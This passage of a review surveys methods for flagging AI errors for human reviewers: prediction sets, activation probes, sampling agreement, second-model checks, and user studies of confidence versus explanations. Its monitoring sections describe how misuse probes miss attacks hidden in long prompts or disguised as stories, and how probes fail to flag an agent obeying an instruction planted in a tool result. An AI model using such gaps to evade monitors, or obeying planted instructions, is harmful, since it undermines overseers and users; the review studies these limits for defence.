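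Under the strict version, people are always wrong when the set lacks the right answer. Overall accuracy is therefore the coverage multiplied by how often people choose correctly when the set contains the right answer. In a hypothetical example, sets with 99% coverage are long, and people choose the right answer 78% of the time when it is there, so overall accuracy is 77%. At 95% coverage, they choose correctly 85% of the time when the answer is there, and overall accuracy rises to 81%. At 85% coverage, the sets are short and that rate rises to 92%, but overall accuracy falls to 78%.

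The best coverage level depends on how people behave, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez test different levels on real users to find it. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. One person's choice then provides evidence about several levels, which makes the search much faster.

A gain in average accuracy can hide new errors. If people are right on 75% of 1,000 cases alone and on 81% with the strict system at 95% coverage, they get about 60 more right overall. But 50 of the sets lack the right answer, and people might have got 30 of those cases right without the system. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call such errors counterfactual harm and present a method that keeps their frequency below a chosen limit.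 They found a trade-off between accuracy and harm when they applied the method to human predictions from two studies.

The objection about private knowledge still applies to the strict system, because people can't act on such knowledge when it supports an answer outside the set. The participants who labelled images had little private knowledge, since they saw the same pictures as the model. But a doctor may have just learned that a spot is growing quickly, and a set without melanoma would block the diagnosis that this fact supports.

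The same problem arises with several experts. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) proposes a method that chooses which experts to consult on each case and drops anyone whose first answer falls outside the prediction set. The method improved accuracy in simulations based on recorded image labels, but in a clinic it could exclude the only doctor who knows something the model doesn't.

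### Letting the person start the set

A newer approach asks the person for a list of plausible answers first, so that private knowledge can affect the set itself. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the AI remove unlikely answers from the person's list and add likely ones that the person missed. The method uses two thresholds, *b* for answers on the person's list and *a* for all others:

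- keep a listed answer if s(x, y) ≤ b;
- add an unlisted answer if s(x, y) ≤ a.

The calibration cases now include the person's list as well as the right answer. Cases where the list contained the right answer determine *b*, which limits how often the AI removes that answer. Cases where the list missed the right answer determine *a*, which sets how often the AI adds it.

Suppose *b* is 0.98 and *a* is 0.60, so an answer on the doctor's list stays in the set if the AI gives it at least 2%, and any other answer needs at least 40%. The doctor lists eczema, and also melanoma because the spot has grown quickly. From the photograph, the AI gives 55% to psoriasis, 35% to eczema, 6% to a fungal infection and 4% to melanoma. The final set is psoriasis, eczema and melanoma. An ordinary set with a 15% cut-off would have left melanoma out.

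Noorani and colleagues tested the method on noisy images that many people had already labeled. On the noisiest images, the most common human label was right 72% of the time. Starting from that label, the method produced sets with 88% coverage and an average of 1.36 members, while the AI's own sets averaged 1.48 members at the same coverage. On clearer images, the joint sets reached 98% coverage with an average of 1.43 members, compared with 2.27 for the AI alone.

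Another experiment used synthetic medical records, with lists from a rule-based diagnostic program in place of a doctor's. The first diagnosis on the list was right 71% of the time. With GPT-5 as the AI, coverage rose to 91% and the sets averaged 1.59 diagnoses, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5 alone. These sets were better, but no one used them to make decisions.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, a 2026 follow-up by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, did have people make decisions. Fifty participants completed 20 trials each. In each trial, they saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed the number of shapes of a given kind as a range of three whole numbers. An AI that had received a noisier version of the image responded with a prediction set. Participants then saw the image again for half a second and revised their range, the AI responded once more,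 and they gave a final range.

The method in this experiment adjusts its thresholds after each case, once the right answer is known. It therefore doesn't need exchangeability, which would fail if people changed their lists in response to the AI. But someone has to supply the right answer each time, which is often slow or impossible in real oversight.

The AI's sets strongly affected what people did. Under one setting, participants whose range had contained the right number dropped that number in 35% of trials where the AI's set excluded it, but in only 5% of trials where the set included it. Under another, participants whose range had missed the right number changed it to include that number in 36% of trials where the AI's set included it and 6% of trials where it didn't. Harder images could account for part of these gaps, since both the AI and people are more likely to make errors on them.

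Noorani and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to three versions of the method, which avoids that problem. People abandoned right answers less often with a version that allowed the AI fewer harmful omissions, and recovered from mistakes more often with one that required it to supply more missing answers. However, every group used joint sets, so the experiment cannot show whether starting from the person's list leads to better decisions than ordinary conformal sets or no AI help.

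## Can probes and repeated sampling warn reviewers of a language model's errors?

A prediction set requires a list of possible answers, which a chatbot's paragraph or a new piece of code doesn't have. Warnings about such outputs usually come from the model's internal activations, its answers to the same question asked repeatedly, or a second model. A probe on the activations is an external trust score, but agreement between repeated answers is closer to the model's own confidence because it uses no outside data or judge.

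### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations or hidden states. A linear probe takes the list for one token, or the average over all tokens, and turns it into a probability. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, give the standard form, which they use to detect harmful requests. If z₁ to z_D are the activations, w₁ to w_D are the probe's weights and *b* is a constant, then

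s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

To build a probe for errors, developers go through three steps:

1. Have the model answer many questions, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at a chosen layer for each answer.
3. Adjust the weights to make the average penalty as small as possible, where the penalty is −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one.

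Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with values 2 and −1, and the probe had weights 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4. Then s = −0.4 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the probability that the answer is right is about 67%. The penalty is 0.40 if the answer was right and 1.10 if it was wrong. After training, scoring a new answer takes one multiplication per activation and a sum, which is almost no computation. But the weights work only for the model and layer they were trained on, and training requires a supply of marked answers.

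### Before and after the answer

A probe can produce a score before the model has written anything. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and recorded its activations at the last token of each task description. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of the tasks. On tasks held back from training, the probe predicted whether the first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

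Longer task descriptions tend to go with harder tasks, so the probe might have been detecting only length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco used a linear fit to remove the part of each activation that length could predict. Other signs of difficulty, such as the topic, could still account for much of the result. Because this probe runs before any code exists, every program the model might write for a task gets the same score. The score can help decide which tasks to give the model, but it can't distinguish good attempts at a task from bad ones.

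*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one probe on the question and another on the finished answer, in a system that runs on a local device and passes doubtful questions to a person. The researchers first fine-tuned the model, Qwen 3.5 4B, so that its activations would carry more information about whether its answers were right. On medical exam questions, the AUROC was 0.83 for the answer probe and 0.63 for the question probe. On a set of general reasoning problems, it was 0.92 for the answer probe and 0.81 for the question probe.

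The researchers then ranked the system's answers by the probe's score and withheld the lowest-ranked 10%. On the reasoning problems, 11.3% of questions got a wrong answer when nothing was withheld. Withholding a random 10% would have reduced this to about 10.2%. Using the probe reduced it to 4.9%, compared with 7.6% for sequence likelihood, the probability the model assigned to its own wording. The probe did better than the standard confidence measures in five of six combinations of task and hardware setting, and about one point worse than two of them in the sixth. It helped less on the medical questions, where the system withheld 8.7% of answers and removed only 32% of the errors.

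### Is the information already in the text?

Activations sound like privileged evidence, but there is a simple argument that they contain nothing new. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states it formally. Let *O* be everything the model has received, including the tokens it has generated so far, and let *A* be its activations. In a model with fixed weights, *A* is the result of a calculation on *O*, so A = f(O). If *Y* is whether the output is right, then

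I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that someone who already has *O* learns nothing more about *Y* from *A*. Any rule that uses the activations is also a rule that uses the text, because one could run the calculation *f* first.

This limits what a probe could add only for an ideal observer with unlimited data and computing power. A classifier trained on a few thousand texts may never find the pattern that the model's processing has already brought out, and a person can't calculate *f* by reading. The argument also assumes that the observer has the full input. A reviewer who sees an answer but not the hidden instructions or reasoning behind it has less than *O*, so the activations may contain information the reviewer lacks.

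How much a probe adds in practice depends on what it is compared with. Alkiek and colleagues trained a text classifier on the questions alone. Its AUROC was 0.53 on the medical questions, barely better than guessing, and 0.74 on the reasoning problems. The probe on the question scored higher on both, which suggests that the activations helped predict which questions this particular model would get wrong, beyond what could be predicted from the text of the questions.

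Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a much stronger comparison. Their baseline combined the question, the response, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They tested two small models on cybersecurity questions. One task was to supply the catalogue code for a described attack or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that didn't exist. The other was multiple choice. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

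| | Baseline without activations | Probe alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue codes | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.915 added only 0.004 to the score achieved without it. The baseline for the catalogue codes was probably helped by the fact that the same invented codes could appear in both the training and the test data. On the multiple-choice questions, the probe alone did better than everything else combined. But the text part of that baseline used only word and character counts, and a language model reading the same text might have matched the probe.

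In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that a probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic puzzles predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated their conclusion by then. The exclusion matters because in an earlier test, which used everything up to the final-answer line, 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been checking a stated answer rather than predicting a later one. On a second set of puzzles, simple facts about the question combined with token probabilities predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's performance, since it scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers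 to the same question. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

A probe can use activations from a model other than the one that wrote the answer, if the information it needs is in the text. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) use a separate "observer" model that reads a finished answer, and they predict whether the answer is faithful to its source documents. The AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when averaged task by task. The second figure is fairer, because some tasks had more errors than others and a probe can raise the pooled score just by recognising the task. This approach would suit an organisation that uses a commercial model without access to its activations.

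The best argument for probes is therefore that they require little extra computation. Gao found that recording the activations caused no measurable delay on single requests. In two of Gao's four tests, adding activations to a text-based monitor also clearly improved detection at a strict alarm setting. The monitor caught 64% of high-stakes requests instead of 38%, and 72% of requests the model would refuse instead of 61%. In a third test, adding activations did not help.

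### Asking the same question again

Language models choose each token partly at random, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. An answer that names the same city ten times out of ten is consistent, though it may still be wrong. If the answers name four different cities, most of those cities must be wrong.

Answers can be worded differently and mean the same thing, so a common method, semantic entropy, first groups them by meaning. If pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

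H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is about 0.90. Higher entropy is a reason for doubt. The method needs no labels and works without access to the model's activations. At least one fact-checking system uses agreement between its own samples as its confidence score. The drawback is that ten extra answers take about ten times as much computing as one.

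A probe may not be worth adding when several sampled answers are already available. In Kirin's experiment, once several answers to the same question were finished, adding the early probe to a measure of their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to withhold an answer.

Agreement among samples measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. If a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty, it will give that year every time, and the entropy of its answers will be 0. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of the model's belief but no further evidence about the treaty.

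Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They then tested how well several methods distinguished right answers from these errors and from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

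| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition. Every error in that column has perfect agreement, while some right answers don't, so agreement can only make the errors look safer. The other methods also got worse, which is more informative. When a model is confidently wrong, its activations look more like those of a model that is right.

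Better models may not solve this problem. Across nine models from two families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for today's much stronger models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

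### Asking a second model

Two models often make different self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A check by Llama might not catch the other 90%, because a model that doesn't consistently make an error itself may still fail to reject it. Llama was also five times the size of Qwen, so the overlap was probably low because Llama made fewer errors.

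The method in the last row of the table uses this difference. A second model reads the first model's answer, a separate probe scores the second model's activations, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The best second model was usually a larger one from another family. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight for the smaller model's own probe was zero.

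A simpler method is to give a second model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is right. Cheap models can do this almost as well as expensive ones. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested GPT-6 models and several inexpensive alternatives on five types of error. On one type, it reports a balanced accuracy of 81.6% for GPT-6 Sol and 78.9% for the cheapest model, at about 0.5% of the cost. The ranking of the cheap models changed from one type of error to another, so a model's result on one type doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

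A single call to a checking model can miss errors, especially in a long output. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes a method for checking forms that a model fills in from a document, such as the vendor, date and total on an invoice. The method makes five calls to a checking model with different instructions. Some calls check the form as a whole and others check each field. Because one wrong field makes the form wrong, the method combines field scores into a form score using the harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one score is low. For example, four fields with scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98 have an ordinary average of 0.54 but a harmonic mean of 0.10. On all four test sets, the method was better than a single check at ranking wrong forms below correct ones.

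Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, the company that developed the method, and they write that it lets businesses review only 1% to 5% of cases by hand. In their own tests, however, the best model got every field right on only 40% to 77% of documents, depending on the test set. Even a trust score that flagged exactly the documents with errors would have sent at least 23% of documents to a person.

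The rate of false alarms can matter more than the number of errors caught. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested how well several models found false statements in scientific peer reviews, including 20 that had occurred naturally. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught all 20 with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If 20 of 2,000 outputs were wrong, the first model would flag about 458 outputs to find all 20 errors at these rates, and the second would flag about 23 to find 17. The detection rates come from only 20 real cases, so the gap between 85% and 100% is three errors.

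### When only outside evidence will do

A second model may have learned the same error from the same sources, in which case its agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct. Reviewers can avoid this problem by checking the answer against evidence that neither model produced, such as a document, a measurement or the result of running the code.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sort errors by cause and argue that each cause calls for a different check. A model that lacks a fact, or whose reasoning is unstable, tends to give varying answers, so probes and agreement between samples can help. A model that has learned something false answers consistently, and the most direct check is to compare its answer with outside evidence. Sometimes a model knows the right fact but answers wrongly because of a phrase in the question. In their example, the question describes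 a musician on the Warner Bros. label who was never associated with an act called the All-Stars, and the model picks Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart even though Clapton was associated with that act. For such errors, Tong and colleagues remove the most influential phrase and see how the model's preference changes.

Their results support using outside evidence when it is relevant to the question. On questions about scientists, a checker with the scientists' full profiles had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for a probe. On grade-school arithmetic, where there was little to look up, the same checker scored 0.51 and a measure of agreement scored 0.79. However, the causes of error don't match the most effective checks as closely as the theory predicts. Only about 5% of the errors about scientists came from false knowledge, so the 0.99 mostly shows that a good reference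 exposes errors of any kind. On trivia questions, where false knowledge caused 48% of errors, removing phrases (0.95) worked better than the evidence checker (0.82).

### Google's two-stage check

A probe that needs little compute can share the work with a checker that needs more. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Although these probes target misuse, the same arrangement would also work for wrong answers.

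It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, let the request through;
- if it is at or above τ₂, treat the request as an attack;
- if it is in between, ask a larger language model to decide.

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the larger model, which costs more. In the tests, passing about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all requests are harmless.

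The probes had trouble with distribution shift. One that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks buried in very long ones. Suppose, for example, that ten suspicious tokens in a row score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000, so only the short prompt would raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over short windows of ten tokens and took the highest result, which in this example is 5 for both prompts. Their chosen probe, built this way, missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as harmless-looking stories, twice as many as Flash did.

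Sending the middle band of probe scores to a larger model catches the probe's errors only if those errors fall within the band. An attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the larger model.

### From ranking to alarms

Most of the figures above are AUROCs, but a working monitor has a single threshold, usually a strict one because reviewers can't handle many false alarms. Gao tested the effect of having to fix that threshold in advance.

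In the most striking test, an AI agent based on Qwen2.5-7B carried out simulated office tasks, and one of its tools returned text containing an attacker's instruction. The probes scored the agent's activations just after it received this text and predicted whether it would obey the instruction. The agent attempted each task up to ten times. Gao set the thresholds on separate tasks, aiming for alarms on no more than 5% or 10% of tasks with safe attempts. The table shows how the monitors did on this test and on the two where activations had helped.

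| What the monitor predicted | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests (activations and text) | 0.96 | 64% | 74% |
| Requests the model refuses (activations and text) | 0.93 | 72% | 78% |
| Agent obeys the attacker (main probe) | 0.80 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Agent obeys the attacker (secondary probe) | 0.92 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |

The secondary probe ranked single attempts very well but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. This can happen if a few safe cases get the highest scores. For example, among 100 safe and 100 unsafe cases, eight safe ones could score highest, followed by all the unsafe ones and then the other 92 safe ones. Each unsafe case would outrank 92 of the 100 safe ones, so the AUROC would be 0.92. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms would catch no unsafe cases, because it would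 fall among the top eight scores, which all belong to safe cases.

Part of the trouble is the unit of counting. Gao's 0.92 is for single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applied to whole tasks with up to ten attempts each, and a person pays for an alarm on any of them. If each of *n* independent steps has a false-alarm rate of *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% per step, this comes to 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. These figures assume that the steps are independent, which steps in the same task rarely are. Without that assumption, the ten-step figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. To keep the ten-step figure at 5% with independent steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

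Setting a strict threshold also takes dozens of safe cases. The most cautious choice based on past data is to raise an alarm only when a score is higher than that of every safe case so far. This still allows more than 5% false alarms if none of those cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of all safe cases. With *m* independent cases, the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so at least 59 are necessary to be 95% confident in a 5% limit. Ten steps from one task don't count as ten independent cases. Gao's fourth test, on an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 independent safe cases, so no threshold could meet even a 10% limit with that confidence, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.87.

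Having enough safe cases to set a threshold doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything, or that the false-alarm limit holds when conditions change. For the agent that received planted instructions, Gao had 100 safe cases for setting thresholds. The main probe's threshold was set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (19%). If the two sets of cases were alike, there would be a less than 1 in 500 chance of this happening.

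The study doesn't show that probes generally fail as alarms, because the zero comes from one small model and one kind of attack, with 38 unsafe cases where Gao had planned for at least 40. The results in the first two rows of the table are respectable, and none of the four tests involved wrong answers to questions. But the arithmetic applies to any score with a threshold, including agreement between samples and a second model's verdict. Few of the studies that report an AUROC for errors also report how many errors a strict setting would catch.

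### What reviewers would receive

No published study seems to have shown probe scores to human reviewers and measured their decisions. Alkiek and colleagues counted one fewer error whenever a question the model had got wrong was deferred, regardless of how a person would have answered it. Gao did not measure how much work the alarms would cause.

The deferral figures indicate how accurate a reviewer would have to be to improve on the model. On the reasoning problems, using the probe to defer 10% of questions reduced wrong answers from 11.3% to 4.9% of the total, so about 64 of every 100 deferred answers were wrong. A reviewer would therefore have to get more than 36 of those 100 right. With sequence likelihood, only about 37 of every 100 deferred answers were wrong, so the reviewer would have to get more than 63 right. If reviewers were right on 70% of deferred questions in both cases, the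 final error rate would be 7.9% with the probe and 10.6% with sequence likelihood. Nobody has measured whether people reach 70% on the questions that the probe selects.

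## Which helps more when explanations and scores are tested side by side?

Experiments on heatmaps and on prediction sets usually differ in the task, the people and the model, so comparing their results doesn't show which helps more. A few experiments have tested both explanations and scores on the same task, nearly always using the model's own confidence as the score.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

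Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave online workers eight facts from a person's 1994 census record, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Beside each fact, participants saw how many people in ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, they completed 40 more in which they made their own prediction, saw some information from an AI, and then chose between their prediction and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

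The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight groups that differed in three ways. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. For half of the participants, the AI lacked the marital status of the person in each case, which was the most informative of the eight facts, and the participants knew this. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, so the AI was unsure about many of them. The AI was right on 75% of the cases and people alone on 65%.

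Participants who didn't see the AI's confidence chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it chose the prediction much more often when the confidence was above 80%, even if the prediction was hidden. Showing the score therefore changed people's trust as intended, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Even on low-confidence cases, people with the AI's help were no more accurate than the AI alone.

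In the second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of SHAP feature weights instead of the AI's confidence figure. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared them with the nine people from the first experiment who had seen only the prediction and the nine who had also seen the confidence figure. The chart had no visible effect on trust. People chose the AI's prediction about as often when its confidence was close to chance as when it was close to certainty, and their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower than that of the other groups.

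In principle, a reader could work out the AI's confidence by adding up the bars, because a total close to zero means low confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Marriage, for example, is a sensible reason to predict a higher income, but it could have the longest bar whether or not the AI was confident.

The first experiment's null result on accuracy deserves more weight than the second's. By a rough calculation that treats the decisions as independent, the first experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three percentage points from showing confidence. The second, with nine people per group, could have missed an effect of about six points in either direction. The difference in trust between the confidence and explanation groups was large enough to detect even in samples that small.

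### When people and the AI find the same cases hard

The cases on which the AI was unsure were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. The gap was narrower when the AI was unsure, but replacing its answers with their own would still not have improved accuracy on average. When the AI was confident, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changed few decisions.

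A good score can then be useless, as these made-up numbers show. The last column covers people who know more about the cases that are hard for the AI.

| | AI right | People right | Better-informed people right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-confidence cases | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 low-confidence cases | 55 | 52 | 70 |

Always following the AI gives 150 right answers. Following it only when it is confident gives 95 + 52 = 147, so someone who uses the score exactly as intended gets three fewer right. With the better-informed people, the same rule gives 95 + 70 = 165, although the score is equally good in both cases.

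Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had hoped that knowing marital status might give people this kind of advantage. However, the AI was right on 83% of a test sample without that fact and 84% with it, so the fact added very little accuracy.

If a person and an AI disagree, and each is right about half the time in such cases, the person's own certainty might also indicate which of the two to believe.

### Adding information one step at a time

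*Why not both?* (2025) measured that certainty in a similar income task, with the threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. The methods section reports 112 participants, but the abstract reports 120. Each person judged 16 cases, first alone and then with help. One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second also saw the AI's probability, a third saw both of these and the AI's recall for each class, and a fourth saw all this plus SHAP weights for the case and for the model as a whole. The cases were evenly balanced between easy and hard for people, and between confident and unsure predictions by the AI, which was right on 75% of them.

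The last column of the table is the net gain, calculated from the other two columns as the number of switches to a right answer minus the number of switches to a wrong one. This works because every switch in a yes-or-no task either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one.

| Shown to the group | Switched when the AI disagreed | Right after switching | Net right answers gained per 100 disagreements |
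|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Prediction and probability | 37% | 67% | 13 |
| The same, plus recall | 45% | 58% | 7 |
| The same, plus feature weights | 34% | 59% | 6 |

The paper concludes that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy, because the three groups that saw them finished significantly above the AI's 75% and the first group did not. But the first group gained the most from the AI's help. The third and fourth groups were more accurate before they got any help, so they had less to gain. The fourth group also included only people who passed a short quiz on reading the charts. These differences make it hard to rank the four displays. Still, recall and feature weights brought no visible gain in accuracy when added to a probability.

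How much the AI helped depended heavily on the person's own certainty. In three of the four groups, accuracy rose significantly when people were unsure and the AI was confident. When people were confident and the AI was not, its help made almost no difference. When both were confident, the group shown feature weights became significantly less accurate, perhaps because people abandoned correct answers after seeing a confident prediction with reasons.

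Showing participants the AI's recall strongly affected how often they accepted its predictions, but this may have been partly because they misunderstood the figure. Recall is the share of a class that the model finds. When participants were unsure and the AI was confident, those who saw only the probability switched to its high-income predictions 57% of the time, compared with 41% for those who also saw its poor recall for that class. For low-income predictions, where recall was 91%, the rates were 60% without the recall figure and 89% with it. However, someone deciding whether to accept a prediction needs to know the model's precision, which is the share of its predictions for a class that are right. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have high incomes, and an AI predicts a high income for 60 people and is right about 50 of them. Its recall is 50%, but its precision is 83%. *Why not both?* itself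 describes recall as if it were precision.

Feature weights improved people's understanding of the model. In a final test, 64% of the group that had seen them could pick out the most influential fact about a particular person, and nobody in the other groups could. The group that had seen the weights was also better at predicting the AI's answer and at saying what would change it. It was no better at judging whether a prediction was right, though only two questions tested this.

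Two smaller comparisons also favour confidence, but neither isolates its effect well. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and either feature weights for the case or a summary of the model's logic. The table shows how often people decided correctly when the AI was right, calculated from the fitted odds.

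| | Summary of the model's logic | Feature weights for the case |
|---|---|---|
| AI unsure | 49% | 59% |
| AI confident | 73% | 81% |

Confidence made the larger difference. But the researchers varied how confident the AI was, not whether people could see its confidence. An AI tends to be confident on clear cases that people also get right on their own. The study also had no group without an explanation.

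*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six aids, with 18 people each, on questions about meals for people with diabetes. Accuracy rose significantly among people who saw the AI's confidence. It also rose with one of two kinds of explanation, but the paper is inconsistent about which. It is the written kind in the abstract and the visual kind in the results section.

### Physicians and the public

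People with professional training might benefit more from an explanation than online workers do. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. Some participants saw an AI's diagnosis and its confidence, without an explanation. Others saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

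The public had an easier task, deciding whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed from their answers without the AI to their answers with it.

| Type of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
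| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a type of help raised accuracy when the AI was right, the more it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, as happens when people simply defer more. The written explanation had the highest overall accuracy because the AI was usually right, though the overall differences between types of help were not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanation would beat the plain diagnosis only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Participants averaged 76% accuracy and would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, which was right 83% of the time.

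For each photograph, the physicians had to name up to three possible diagnoses from dozens of skin conditions. Without help, they put the right one first in 11.5% of cases. The AI's diagnosis and confidence raised this by 25.8 points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the plain diagnosis to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation. The study therefore can't establish that explanations held physicians back. An MIT news article by Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but this is true only of the averages.

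Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors, because its wrong diagnoses hardly changed their accuracy. Physicians may well be harder to mislead than the public, but the change in accuracy is a poor test of this. The physicians had so few right answers to begin with that their accuracy had little room to fall, and a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected.

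Physicians may have relied on the AI too little. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but physicians using it put the right diagnosis first in about a third of cases and among their three diagnoses in about 60%. Many apparently added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

The written explanations had one clear advantage for physicians, whose confidence better matched whether they were right. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without any AI help. This can help physicians decide when to ask for a second opinion, even if their first answers are no better.

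A radiology experiment also found a benefit in accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians diagnoses from a language model in several formats. Physicians were 7.2 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with no explanation, and 9.7 points more accurate than with a list of alternative diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning may give a specialist separate claims to check against the scan, while GPT-4V's explanations in the skin study often cited features that were ambiguous or barely visible. The difference between formats is a reason not to generalise from either study to all explanations for physicians.

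### What a misleading score costs

In most of these experiments, the confidence figure was fairly accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of inaccurate confidence ratings. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles.

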